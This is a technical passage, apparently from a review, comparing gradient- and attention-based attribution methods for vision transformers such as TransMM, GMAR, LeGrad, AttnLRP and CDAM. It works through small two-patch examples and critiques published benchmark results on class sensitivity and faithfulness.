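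Chefer and colleagues give little justification for discarding this information. They write that keeping positive values resembles the positive relevance of LRP, and for TransMM they refer to their earlier method. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (May 2026) examined why later researchers followed them, and compared TransMM with versions that keep the signed gradient or use its absolute value.

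In photographs with animals of two classes, the signed version marked the target animal in red and the other in blue, whereas TransMM often gave the other animal some positive weight. But in photographs of a single object, the signed version could not show the whole object. The study's explanation is that the score of one class can fall in favour of any of the other 999 classes. Without a second object in the picture, their combined influence has no clear location and can even point to the background. The study therefore compares the target with a second class, for example by explaining the difference between their scores. Absolute gradients gave nearly the same map for every class. The evidence for all three patterns is mainly example images.

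A larger comparison favours clipping, although it measures location. *DEX-AR* applied its own gradient-weighted method to four vision-language models with and without clipping the attention gradients, and compared the maps with the outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC. The figures are intersection over union, in percent:

| Model | Signed gradients | Clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 31.56 | 36.34 |
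| BakLLaVA | 35.09 | 35.85 |
| PaliGemma | 22.90 | 23.55 |
| Florence-2 | 30.44 | 32.48 |

When the comparison was repeated with gradients from only the final output instead of each layer, clipping helped LLaVA even more (33.05 against 24.54) but made almost no difference to PaliGemma and Florence-2. These gains show that clipping produces neater maps, but they don't establish that the discarded evidence was unimportant to the model.

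Signed gradients also have the problem that led Wu and colleagues to reject signed weights for TokenTM. Two negative links in a row multiply to give a positive path, which does not necessarily support the class.

### How the scale of the scores changes the map

The identity matrix in TransMM is fixed, whereas Ā grows with the gradients, so the relative brightness of the patches depends on the scale of the class scores. This conclusion follows from the formula rather than from an experiment.

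Suppose the classifier's weights and biases all double. Every score and every gradient doubles, and the ranking of the classes stays the same. For "dog", the [CLS] row of Ā₂ becomes (0, 1.7, 0) and the dog row of Ā₁ becomes (0, 0.8, 0.2). The final row is

(1, 1.7 × 1.8, 1.7 × 0.2) = (1, 3.06, 0.34)

The dog patch is now 9 times as bright as the cat patch, down from 14. Rescaling the finished map for display cannot restore the earlier ratio.

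Expanding the product shows the cause. If s is the factor by which the gradients grow, the matrix for two layers is

R = I + s(Ā₁ + Ā₂) + s²Ā₂Ā₁

Paths that use the attention of one layer grow with s, but paths that use both layers grow with s². Small gradients make the map close to a sum of the separate layers, and large ones make it close to the pure product Ā₂Ā₁. In the example, the dog-to-cat ratio is 4 + 10/s:

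| Gradient scale s | Dog patch | Cat patch | Dog ÷ cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.021 | 24 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.085 | 14 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 0.34 | 9 |
| 10 | 42.5 | 8.5 | 5 |

The scale can also change the ranking of the patches. If the dog position had taken mostly from the cat patch in layer 1, with a row of (0, 0.1, 0.4) in Ā₁, the dog patch would be brighter at scales below about 3.3, and the cat patch would be brighter at larger scales.

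The squared term also shows some double counting. A gradient in layer 1 already includes the effect of layer 2, because the backward pass goes through layer 2 to reach it. Multiplying by Ā₂ counts that effect again. When the score doubles, the squared term quadruples, but a path's true contribution to the score would only double.

Taking the gradient of a class's probability p instead of its score changes the gradient's scale by a different amount for each image. The derivative of p with respect to the class's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A confident prediction therefore has much smaller gradients, and its map gives less weight to paths through several layers.

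Transformer Attribution has the same dependence, since its gradients grow with the scores while its relevance always starts from 1. Its maps may be close to the additive extreme, because the attention matrices of one layer share a total relevance of at most 1 and have 465,708 entries in ViT-Base. The products of gradient and relevance are therefore small, and paths through several layers add little, unless the gradients are very large or large positive and negative relevance values offset one another.

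One remedy is to make each non-zero row of Ā sum to 1. The [CLS] row for "dog" is then (1, 1.8, 0.2) at any scale. But this gives a row with negligible gradients the same total as a row that strongly affects the score.

Chefer and colleagues knew that the gradients change the balance between attention and the identity matrix. Before applying TransMM's cross-attention rules, they subtract the identity from the accumulated map and normalise the rows of the remainder, so that a token's own content and what it took from other tokens count equally. Without this step, the average precision of object masks made with DETR, an object detector, fell from 13.1 to 11.7. The self-attention rule, the only one a standard vision transformer needs, has no such normalisation.

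### The benchmark results of 2021

Chefer and colleagues published the main evidence for Transformer Attribution at CVPR 2021. They tested the method on ViT-Base with two sets of ImageNet photographs. For the deletion test, they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in the 50,000 validation images and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. The segmentation test used 4,276 images with human-drawn outlines, covering 445 categories.

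The Grad-CAM baseline treats the heads of the last attention layer as its feature maps. The partial LRP baseline uses the relevance of the last layer's attention, following Voita and colleagues. Their *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) studied which heads of a translation model matter, so it stopped propagating relevance at the heads instead of continuing to the input.

| Method | Mean intersection over union (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) |
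|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 32.89 | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.82 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Partial LRP | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |

Transformer Attribution scored best on all three measures. It beat rollout by 6.5 points in segmentation, but by only 3 points when the most important pixels were masked first and 1 point when the least important were masked first. Rollout clearly beat raw attention here, but not in Wu and colleagues' later ImageNet results with DeiT, so the ranking of the baselines varies across models and set-ups.

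The deletion figures in the table use maps for the model's predicted class. With maps for the correct class, which Chefer and colleagues call the target class, Transformer Attribution improved from 17.03 to 16.04 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 54.16 to 55.04 when the least important were removed first. Grad-CAM improved by 0.5 points in both orders, while both forms of LRP stayed essentially the same. The predicted and correct classes differ only for images that the model gets wrong, so the whole improvement comes from those images. This confirms that the map changes with the class, but it does not test whether the map correctly locates the model's evidence for each of two objects in the same photograph.

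The paper relies on examples to show that its maps are class-specific. In photographs of a dog with a cat and an elephant with a zebra, only Grad-CAM and Transformer Attribution gave different maps for the two animals, and Chefer and colleagues found the Grad-CAM maps unconvincing. Of the methods they tried on film reviews, only Transformer Attribution could highlight words supporting either a positive or a negative verdict. The language model had split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the method assigned the two pieces to opposite verdicts.

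On the reviews, a method can also score higher because it doesn't distinguish between classes. Human annotators had marked whole passages as reasons for a verdict. Partial LRP highlighted both positive and negative words, and Chefer and colleagues note that this brought its results closer to the annotators' marks.

### Relevance or plain attention

On ViT-Base, the two methods differ only in whether they multiply the gradients by relevance or by attention. The results were close:

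| Method | Most important first, predicted class | Most important first, correct class | Least important first, predicted class | Least important first, correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 16.04 | 54.16 | 55.04 |
| TransMM | 17.32 | 16.72 | 54.61 | 55.67 |

Transformer Attribution did slightly better when masking started with the most important pixels, and TransMM did slightly better in the reverse order. Chefer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, by adding LRP to TransMM and changing nothing else. The image results stayed at 51.10 when the most important inputs were masked first and fell from 63.24 to 62.41 in the reverse order. They concluded that LRP was unnecessary, and these figures support that conclusion, given how much extra code LRP requires.

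Other researchers kept working on LRP because they wanted maps whose values add up to the score, which TransMM's do not. Ali and colleagues found that input × gradient fails to conserve relevance because of the attention heads and layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of its input, so scaling up the input hardly changes the output, and almost all the relevance is lost. With a variance of 1 and a stabilising constant of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains.

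Their remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants during the backward pass, so that all relevance flows through the value vectors. In the one-layer example, this gives the same +2.0 and −0.3 as the products of attention and gradient, because both calculations split the same sum. They reported better results than earlier methods, including TransMM, in most of their tests. The tests covered text, molecules and handwritten digits represented as graphs, but not photographs in a standard vision transformer. AttnLRP, a later method, also sends relevance through the softmax and the match between queries and keys, according to *Playing the network backward*.

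In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that these rules still fail on newer designs. In five models that merge patches or restrict attention to windows, a direct extension of AttnLRP let the total relevance fall to zero or grow several times over. The maps still located the objects well, because a map's brightest point can be in the right place even when its values add up to zero. A good segmentation score therefore doesn't show whether the relevance behind a map is a valid breakdown of the prediction.

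### How much the other layers add

Chefer and colleagues also removed parts of Transformer Attribution one at a time:

| Version | Mean intersection over union | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention in place of gradients | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Last block only | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| A single block near the input | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

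Applying gradient and relevance weighting to the last block alone gives a segmentation score of 59.93, compared with 46.37 for the same block's raw attention and 55.42 for rollout over all 12 layers. This achieves 87% of the full method's gain over raw attention. Including the other 11 layers adds 2 points in segmentation and 1 to 2 points in the deletion tests. Chefer and colleagues attribute most of the method's advantage to the combination of relevance and gradients.

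The argument for multiplying attention across layers in rollout was that tokens in the last layer mix information from many patches and no longer represent single ones. If this mixing badly distorted the maps, the last block alone should have done much worse. Either the tokens apparently still correspond closely enough to their patches for the last block to give a usable map on these images, or the tests are too coarse to detect the difference.

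Wu and colleagues' ablation on ViT-Base seems to contradict this, since combining the layers accounted for nearly all of their improvement. One possible reason is which layer they kept. A single block near the input performs very badly in Chefer and colleagues' table, so a comparison with an early layer alone would make aggregation look essential. Wu and colleagues' single-layer version also lacked propagated relevance.

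How layers are combined matters more in TransMM's tests on other architectures. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the update R + ĀR with ĀR alone, the average precision of the DETR masks fell from 13.1 to 0.1. The ĀR update keeps only paths that use attention in every layer, and TransMM approaches this same limit as the gradients grow.

The version without gradients multiplies attention by relevance, which hardly changes with the class, yet it scores 59.88 on the segmentation benchmark, within about 2 points of the best result. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark while barely distinguishing one class from another.

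## Where the class signal enters: heads, tokens, layers or gradients alone

TransMM applies the class gradient to each attention weight separately, so it can raise one patch's relevance and lower another's within the same head. Later methods apply the class signal to whole heads, tokens or layers, and some don't multiply attention matrices across layers. These choices limit how much the map for "cat" can differ from the map for "dog".

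Jacob Gildenblat's *jacobgil/vit-explain* repository implements gradient attention rollout, a method closely related to TransMM. Like TransMM, it multiplies each attention entry by its gradient. However, it averages over the heads before setting negative values to zero, and it normalises each row after adding the identity matrix. For the class "dog" in the two-layer example, this gives 0.43 for the dog patch and 0.03 for the cat patch, the same 14-to-1 ratio as TransMM. The normalisation keeps each row's sum at 1, but larger gradients still increase the weight of attention relative to the identity matrix.

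### One weight per head

*GMAR* uses the gradient only to decide how much each head counts. For every head, it adds up the absolute gradients of the class score with respect to the attention weights (the L1 norm), or takes the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). It then divides by the total over all heads:

w_h = ‖∇A_h‖ / Σ_k ‖∇A_k‖

Rollout continues with the weighted sum of the heads in place of their plain average.

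In layer 2 of the two-layer example, the "dog" gradients were (0, 2, −1) in head a and (0, 1, −1) in head b. Their L1 norms are 3 and 2, so the heads get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For "cat" the norms are 2 and 3, which reverses the weights. With layer 1 unchanged, the results are:

| Class | Weights of heads a and b | [CLS] row in layer 2 | Dog patch after rollout | Cat patch after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
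| "Dog" | 0.6, 0.4 | (0.2, 0.54, 0.26) | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| "Cat" | 0.4, 0.6 | (0.2, 0.46, 0.34) | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The dog patch is brighter for both classes. The cat patch would be brighter only if head b had more than three quarters of the weight. If every head attended more to the dog than to the cat, no set of weights could reverse the order, because a weighted average always lies between the values it averages. If 12 heads have gradients of similar size, each gets a weight near 1/12 and the map is almost the same as plain rollout.

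The norms also discard the sign of the gradient, so a head that lowers the "cat" score gets as much weight in the "cat" map as one that raises it by the same amount.

The published algorithm also differs from rollout in its update, R ← RA + αI, which adds the identity matrix to the running product instead of to each layer's attention. After two layers the result is A₁A₂ + αA₂ + αI. This has no term for A₁ alone, so the map omits every path that uses attention in layer 1 and skips it in layer 2. The head weights also have no layer index. If head 1 has the same weight in every layer, the map depends on how the heads are numbered, as it does with RFEM.

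GMAR's developers tested it on a ViT-Large model that they had fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The deletion area (lower is better) was 10.6 for GMAR, 12.2 for rollout and 10.1 for Grad-CAM. The insertion score (higher is better) was 12.2 for GMAR, 12.0 for rollout and 10.8 for Grad-CAM. The gain over rollout disappeared when the same researchers tested GMAR on ImageNet a year later. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) reports deletion areas of 0.396 for GMAR and 0.397 for rollout with ViT-Base, and 0.565 and 0.564 with ViT-Large. GMAR's maps for two different classes were also almost identical.

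### One weight per token

Decision-Aware Attention Propagation, the new method in that paper, scores tokens instead of heads. Jo and colleagues calculate a Grad-CAM map for the chosen class and rescale it so that the lowest patch gets 0 and the highest gets 1. [CLS] always gets 1. With these scores as d, they multiply every link by the scores of both its tokens:

T̂_ij = (A + I)_ij d_i d_j

They then divide each row by its sum and multiply the layers together as in rollout. Jo and colleagues show in an appendix that the division removes d_i, because d_i is the same for every entry of row i. As a result, only the score of the token that supplies the information has any effect.

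The formula also shows where the class signal comes from. In the first layer, every link from patch j contains the factor d_j, so the patch's final value is d_j times a quantity that depends on the attention paths and the scores along them. If Grad-CAM gives a patch a score of zero, its final value is also zero, however much attention it receives.

With only two patches, the rescaling would always give scores of 1 and 0. Suppose instead that the image also has background patches with lower scores, which the calculation leaves out, and that the less relevant animal gets 0.25:

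| Class | Score of dog patch | Score of cat patch | Dog patch in the map | Cat patch in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| "Cat" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The map now highlights the patch that matches the class. But dividing each value by its Grad-CAM score leaves the dog patch ahead for both classes, by a factor of 1.46 for "dog" and 1.08 for "cat". The attention paths still give the dog patch more weight, as in plain rollout, and only the Grad-CAM scores put the cat patch ahead for "cat".

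Experiments on ViT-Base support this. The method scored 0.259 for class sensitivity, which measures how much the ranking of patches changes between classes. Grad-CAM alone scored 0.262, and a version that ran plain rollout and multiplied the finished map by d once scored 0.252. Nearly all of the class sensitivity therefore seems to come from Grad-CAM.

Jo and colleagues argue that a different benefit of using the scores in every layer is that the maps from intermediate layers agree better with the final map. The rank correlation between them was 0.865, compared with −0.134 when the scores were used only at the end. Some of this agreement results from the method itself, since the same scores multiply the map at every layer. The paper's main comparison also reports only 0.103, not 0.865, for the same measure, method and model.

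Propagation does seem to help select a sufficient set of patches. When Jo and colleagues kept only the top 10% of patches, ViT-Base retained on average 63% of its original probability for the predicted class if the combined method chose the patches, and 57% if Grad-CAM did. On ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM had a worse deletion area than rollout (0.211 against 0.187), and so did the combined method (0.200).

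### How much each layer counts

Rollout gives attention and the residual path equal shares in every layer. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, calculate the shares from the gradient instead. The method is called GradSkip, after the skip connections, and it does not leave out any layers. It starts from relevance values at the last layer and works backwards:

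R_{l−1} = β_l W_lᵀR_l + (1 − β_l)R_l

W_l is the attention matrix, averaged with a separate weight for each head and rescaled by the sizes of the gradients and tokens. The share of attention is

β_l = Σ|∇O_l ⊙ O_l| / (Σ|∇O_l ⊙ O_l| + Σ|∇O_l ⊙ O_{l−1}|)

where O_l stands for the patch tokens after layer l and ∇O_l for the gradient of the class score with respect to them. If the first sum is 3 and the second is 1, attention gets 0.75 and the skip connection 0.25.

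Buratti and colleagues want attention to contribute little in a layer that hardly changes its tokens. The formula does not do this if O_l is the output of the whole block, as they describe it. In a block that changes nothing, O_l equals O_{l−1}, so the two sums are equal and attention gets a share of one half, as in rollout.

The starting values depend on the gradients at the last layer's patch tokens. In a model that classifies from [CLS], the patch tokens output by the last block don't affect the prediction, so their gradients are zero. The calculation therefore needs tokens from before the last attention step.

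GradSkip weights each head by two measures in equal parts. The first adds up the head's attention weights, each multiplied by the size of the gradient at the token it draws on, and drops heads that fall below 25% of the strongest in the layer. The second is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is high when a head concentrates its attention on a few links, and it is the same whether the class is "dog" or "cat". Because the first measure uses only the sizes of gradients, as in GMAR, GradSkip cannot show that a patch counts against a class.

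Buratti and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet images with ViT-Base, subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area so that higher is better. The table shows the results when they replaced removed pixels with the mean colour, along with the cost of one map in billions of operations:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 69 |
| MUTEX | 0.43 | 1,003 |
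| TIS | 0.42 | 17,809 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 140,927 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.29 | 378 |

MUTEX, TIS and RISE mask parts of the image and run the model again many times. GradSkip scores slightly higher with a small fraction of the computation, which is its main practical advantage. However, it leads MUTEX by only 0.02, and its score falls to 0.37 without the 25% threshold and to 0.38 with a 50% threshold. The researchers chose the threshold on the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test images, so GradSkip's result may be somewhat optimistic.

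### Leaving layers out

*FocusViT* (2026) multiplies attention by class gradients, weights each head separately, and combines only the layers selected by a faithfulness test on validation data. Not every layer carries meaningful content about the object, so including all of them can blur the map. The study reports better faithfulness and sparser maps than existing methods, but describes its class sensitivity only as competitive. Choosing layers this way ties the map to one kind of test, because layers that do well when patches are blacked out may not be the best choice when patches are blurred.

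Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, use a fixed rule that works with any attribution method. Let f_l be the part of the network from layer l onwards and x_l the tokens that enter it. A method called PLUS treats x_l as if it were the input, calculates a map for f_l, and repeats this for every layer. It then adds up the maps:

PLUS = Σ_l map(f_l, x_l)

SkipPLUS starts the sum at the middle layer, so in a 12-layer model it uses only the last six.

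Mehri and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Multiplying small numbers across many layers can leave a map nearly empty. Rescaling can restore values that are uniformly small, but not those that clipping has set to zero. On ViT-Base, ALTI, a method that clips its layer maps and combines them by rollout, produced nearly empty maps and did worse than a random order. TransMM did not have this problem on any of the three models they tested.

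The other reason is noise from early layers. DecompX splits each token's vector into the parts that came from each input token and follows them to the class score. Its maps were noisy when it started at the first layer and much better when it started later. The researchers then dropped the early layers from the sum one at a time and found that the first and middle layers stood out as starting points.

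In the two-layer example, SkipPLUS uses only the second layer. With TransMM's weighting, the dog patch gets 0.85 and the cat patch 0 for "dog", while for "cat" they get 0 and 0.55. The map no longer shows the cat information that reached the dog position in layer 1. SkipPLUS thus assumes that a token in the middle of the network still represents its own patch, the assumption rollout was designed to avoid. Transformer Attribution's last block scores well on its own, which suggests that this assumption is often close enough to true.

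The evaluation tested two models, EVA Large and ViT-Base, on 5,000 ImageNet images and a third model on 2,000 bone X-rays. DecompX combined with SkipPLUS did best overall, except in the insertion tests on EVA Large, where it was close to the best method. Mehri and colleagues removed patches from the model's input instead of painting over them, which avoids having to choose a replacement colour. A transformer allows this because it can process a shorter list of tokens. Removing patches also showed that the insertion tests were undemanding, since even a random order scored highly. The models could recognise the object from an arbitrary selection of patches.

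### Adding layer maps instead of multiplying them

Two other methods were designed from the start to add up layers. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, multiply the positive gradients of [CLS]'s attention by a softened version of the attention itself, then sum over all layers and heads:

map = Σ_layers Σ_heads sigmoid(S) ⊙ (∇A)⁺

S is the [CLS] row of QKᵀ/√d, before the softmax. The sigmoid maps each score to a number between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores in the row. Leem and Seo use it because softmax can produce isolated peaks on plain background, and these peaks dominate both rollout and Transformer Attribution.

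In the one-layer example, the scores were 0.92 for the dog patch and 0.41 for the cat patch. Softmax gives the dog 1.67 times the weight of the cat, but the sigmoid gives it only 1.19 times (0.715 against 0.601). If a background patch had a score of 5, softmax would give it 59 times the dog's weight and the sigmoid 1.39 times. The drawback of the sigmoid is that it departs from the softmax weights the model uses. A patch with a score of 0 still gets a factor of 0.5, even if its softmax weight was almost zero.

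The derivation follows the gradient back through [CLS]'s own skip connections, and the map uses only the [CLS] row of each layer. If information moves from the dog position to the cat position and then to [CLS], the map attributes it to the cat position.

Leem and Seo compared the maps with boxes drawn around the objects in ImageNet images, using ViT-Base. Attention Guided CAM had an average intersection over union of 0.52, compared with 0.36 for rollout and 0.20 for Transformer Attribution. They rescaled each map to a minimum of 0 and counted a patch as part of the object only if it was at least half as bright as the brightest patch. This favours smooth maps, because one strong peak can push the rest of the object below the threshold. The results were closer when the most important pixels were masked first, with areas under the curve of 0.161 for Attention Guided CAM, 0.174 for Transformer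 Attribution and 0.205 for rollout (lower is better).

*LeGrad* (2024) uses only the gradients, not the attention weights themselves. For each layer, it applies the classifier to that layer's tokens and takes the gradient of the resulting class score with respect to the layer's attention weights. It keeps the positive values and averages them over heads and receiving tokens, then over layers.

LeGrad uses only the gradient, which measures how much the score would rise if a token attended more to a patch, regardless of how much it attends now. For "cat" in the two-layer example, head b had an attention weight of 0.5 on the cat position and a gradient of 2. If the weight fell to 0.01 with the same gradient, TransMM's product of weight and gradient would drop from 1.0 to 0.02, while LeGrad would still use 2. LeGrad can therefore highlight a patch that the model could have used but largely ignored.

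Jo and colleagues tested both methods alongside their own on 800 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Deletion, ViT-Base | Deletion, ViT-Large | Insertion, ViT-Base | Insertion, ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.397 | 0.564 | 0.654 | 0.694 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.309 | 0.609 | 0.703 | 0.632 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.383 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation | 0.249 | 0.398 | 0.755 | 0.798 |
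| Attention Guided CAM | 0.235 | 0.379 | 0.759 | 0.794 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.343 | 0.754 | 0.805 |

The best results came from Attention Guided CAM on ViT-Base and LeGrad on ViT-Large, neither of which multiplies attention matrices across layers. Transformer Attribution, which does, scored below even rollout on ViT-Large. These results suggest that a class-specific map doesn't need rollout's matrix product, but they cover only the predicted class.

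### Correcting the backward pass

All the methods described so far use the gradient as the network computes it. LibraGrad and AttnLRP change the backward pass, because ordinary gradients can be a poor measure of how much each part of a transformer contributed.

In matrix products, input × gradient causes the same double counting that Transformer Attribution's normalisation corrects. Blocking the gradient through one factor, or halving it through both, removes the double counting. Activation functions also cause errors. GELU, the usual activation in a vision transformer's MLP, turns −0.5 into −0.154, but input × gradient gives −0.066. Writing GELU as x times a gate, and treating the gate as a constant when computing the gradient, gives the correct −0.154.

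*LibraGrad* (2024) makes corrections of this kind by cutting some backward paths and rescaling others. The forward pass and the prediction stay the same, and any gradient-based method can use the corrected gradients. The corrections are meant to achieve FullGrad-completeness, which means that the contributions of the inputs and the network's bias terms add up to the score.

The size of the gain depends on the method. On MLP-Mixer, an image model that mixes patches with feed-forward layers instead of attention, the corrections raised the masking score of input × gradient from 57.8 to 70.7. They raised a Grad-CAM variant only from 59.8 to 62.8, and HiResCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, from 54.4 to 54.8. Masking in a random order scores about 50. Since MLP-Mixer has no attention, these gains must come from correcting the other operations.

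AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, reaches a similar result from the rules of relevance propagation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, a 2026 study of forecasting models, describes an efficient version that needs only one backward pass:

R = x ⊙ ∇̃y_c

Here ∇̃ is a gradient with modified local rules at activation functions, attention and normalisation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied their rules only in the attention blocks, not the MLPs. The usual rule for activation functions now passes relevance through unchanged. The resulting relevance scores keep their sign, so they can show the dog patch as evidence against "cat", which GMAR, GradSkip and LeGrad cannot do.

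A better-justified backward pass does not necessarily rank patches better. In the ViT-Base tests of Buratti and colleagues, AttnLRP scored 0.29 for insertion minus deletion, the same as Transformer Attribution. The brightest point of its map fell on the object in 48% of images, compared with 77% for Transformer Attribution. AttnLRP used much less computation, at 67 billion operations per map compared with 378 billion. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, although they report tuning every baseline.

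### What "Grad-CAM" means for a vision transformer

Many of these comparisons use Grad-CAM as a baseline, and Decision-Aware Attention Propagation also uses it as an ingredient. In a convolutional network, the feature maps that Grad-CAM needs are easy to identify. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in every transformer block that could supply them:

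- the normalised tokens before attention
- the attention matrix
- the outputs of the separate heads
- the normalised tokens before the MLP
- the output of the MLP
- the output of the whole block.

One can then weight the features by the average gradient over the patch tokens or by the gradient at [CLS]. With 12 layers, these choices give 144 combinations for a single class, not counting the ways of combining heads. Wall and colleagues used ViT-Base to draw the maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some maps covered the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the object. In the last layer, maps weighted by patch gradients were sometimes nearly blank because the classifier uses only [CLS].

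The one-layer example shows how much the choice can matter. One version of Grad-CAM treats the two numbers in each value vector as feature channels. For "dog", the average gradient of the first channel over the two patches is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4, so the dog patch gets 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the cat patch gets −0.4, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Another version treats the [CLS] row of the attention matrix as a single feature map. Its average "dog" gradient is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which multiplies the attention weights 0.5 and 0.3.

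| Feature map | "Dog": dog patch, cat patch | "Cat": dog patch, cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 1.6, 0 | 0, 1.2 |
| [CLS] row of attention | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.3 |

The first version separates the classes. The second only rescales the raw attention map, so the dog patch has the highest score for both classes. With several heads, the second version can do better because each head gets its own weight, but as in GMAR, a single weight cannot change the ranking of patches within a head.

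Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that did. Those 26 used 13 different versions of the adaptation. The search covered only two open conference archives and one journal, so the counts describe a sample of the field.

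A comparison with Grad-CAM is hard to interpret without knowing exactly how Grad-CAM was applied. Chefer and colleagues tested ViT-Base and found that rollout clearly beat a Grad-CAM baseline that used the last layer's attention, but Jo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM clearly beat rollout on the same type of model. The two tests also used different images and masking, so the choice of feature map may not fully explain the disagreement. The same uncertainty affects Jo and colleagues' own method, Decision-Aware Attention Propagation, because its maps depend on the version of Grad-CAM used and their formulas do not specify a layer or feature location.

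## CDAM: class gradients at the last attention layer

Some versions of Grad-CAM take their features from the normalised tokens just before attention. Brocki and colleagues' class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM) use the same tokens, but only in the last block. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the image to get one weight per feature, whereas CDAM keeps a separate gradient for every token. CDAM doesn't multiply attention matrices across layers.

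### The score of one token

The score of token i for class c is

S(i,c) = Σ_j T_ij ∂f_c/∂T_ij

where T_ij is the j-th number in the normalised token that enters the last attention layer, and f_c is the class score. This is input × gradient with tokens in place of pixels, so S is a first-order estimate of how much the class score would fall if zeros replaced token i. It is not exact, because the last block contains a softmax, an MLP and another normalisation. CDAM does not clip negative values. A patch gets a positive score if scaling up its token raises the class score, and a negative one if this lowers it.

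Input × gradient at the pixels sends the gradient back through every block and scores individual colour values. CDAM sends it back through only the last block, to tokens that already encode features such as fur or an ear. Brocki and colleagues suggest that CDAM and Grad-CAM are both sensitive to the class because they work on such high-level features. CDAM has lower resolution, however, because each patch gets a single score. Their main model uses small patches of 8 × 8 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gets 784 scores.

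In their experiments, normalised tokens gave far better results than the same tokens before normalisation. They offer no explanation, but the loss of relevance that Ali and colleagues found at layer normalisation would explain it. Normalisation removes a patch token's scale, so scores taken before it would be close to zero whatever the patch shows.

### Why the scores follow attention

In a single head without bias terms, the attention step gives [CLS] the output o = Σ_m A_m v_m, where A_m is the attention weight and v_m the value vector of token m. Let s_i be the attention logit of patch i, its entry in QKᵀ/√d before the softmax, and let g = ∂f_c/∂o be the gradient of the class score with respect to the output.

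Patch token i affects o through its value vector and its logit. Both are linear in the token, so a token that grows by 1% increases both by 1%. The change in the value vector contributes A_i g·v_i to the score. The change in the logit shifts attention between the tokens. The derivative of the softmax is A_i(1 − A_i) for the patch's own weight and −A_m A_i for every other weight, so ∂o/∂s_i = A_i(v_i − o). Adding the two parts gives

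S(i,c) = A_i [g·v_i + s_i g·(v_i − o)]

The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so a patch with no attention scores zero for every class. The score depends on the class only through g, which is inside the bracket.

In the one-layer example, the logits were 0.92 for the dog patch and 0.41 for the cat patch, the weights were 0.5 and 0.3, and o was (1.7, 0.4). For "dog", g is (1, 0), and the dog patch scores 0.5 × [4 + 0.92 × (4 − 1.7)] = 3.06. The last column of the table gives the true loss when zeros replace the patch's token and the softmax redistributes the attention.

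| Class | Patch | Value part | Attention part | CDAM score | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | Dog | +2.0 | +1.06 | +3.06 | +2.13 |
| "Dog" | Cat | −0.3 | −0.33 | −0.63 | −0.53 |
| "Cat" | Dog | −0.5 | −0.64 | −1.14 | −0.89 |
| "Cat" | Cat | +0.9 | +0.32 | +1.22 | +0.96 |

CDAM gives every effect the correct sign here but overestimates the sizes by 20% to 44%. Its value part equals the product of attention weight and gradient that TransMM computes before clipping, and CDAM adds the attention part to this.

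The attention part makes the sign harder to interpret, because a negative score can mark weak evidence for a class as well as evidence against it. Suppose a patch has a value of 1 for "dog" and a logit of 2, while o stays at 1.7. The bracket is 1 + 2 × (1 − 1.7) = −0.4. The patch shows some evidence for a dog, but its score is negative because it draws attention away from patches with stronger evidence.

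Bias terms change the bracket but not the factor in front of it. With several heads, the score is a sum of such expressions, one per head, each with that head's weight. A patch that no head attends to still scores zero, but the score is no longer a simple multiple of the raw attention map.

Brocki and colleagues arrived at the same rule from data. They compared CDAM scores with attention weights on 200 ImageNet photographs and found that patches with zero attention had zero scores. In an appendix, they split the gradient into the same two parts and concluded that the part with the derivative of the attention weights must vanish or cancel out. They said they had no theoretical argument for this and would have expected the derivative to be nonzero.

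The softmax derivative resolves the difficulty because it also contains A_i, so the rule holds without requiring any term to vanish. But the paper's simplified formula keeps only the value part. In the table, this omits about a third of the dog patch's score for "dog" and more than half of its score for "cat".

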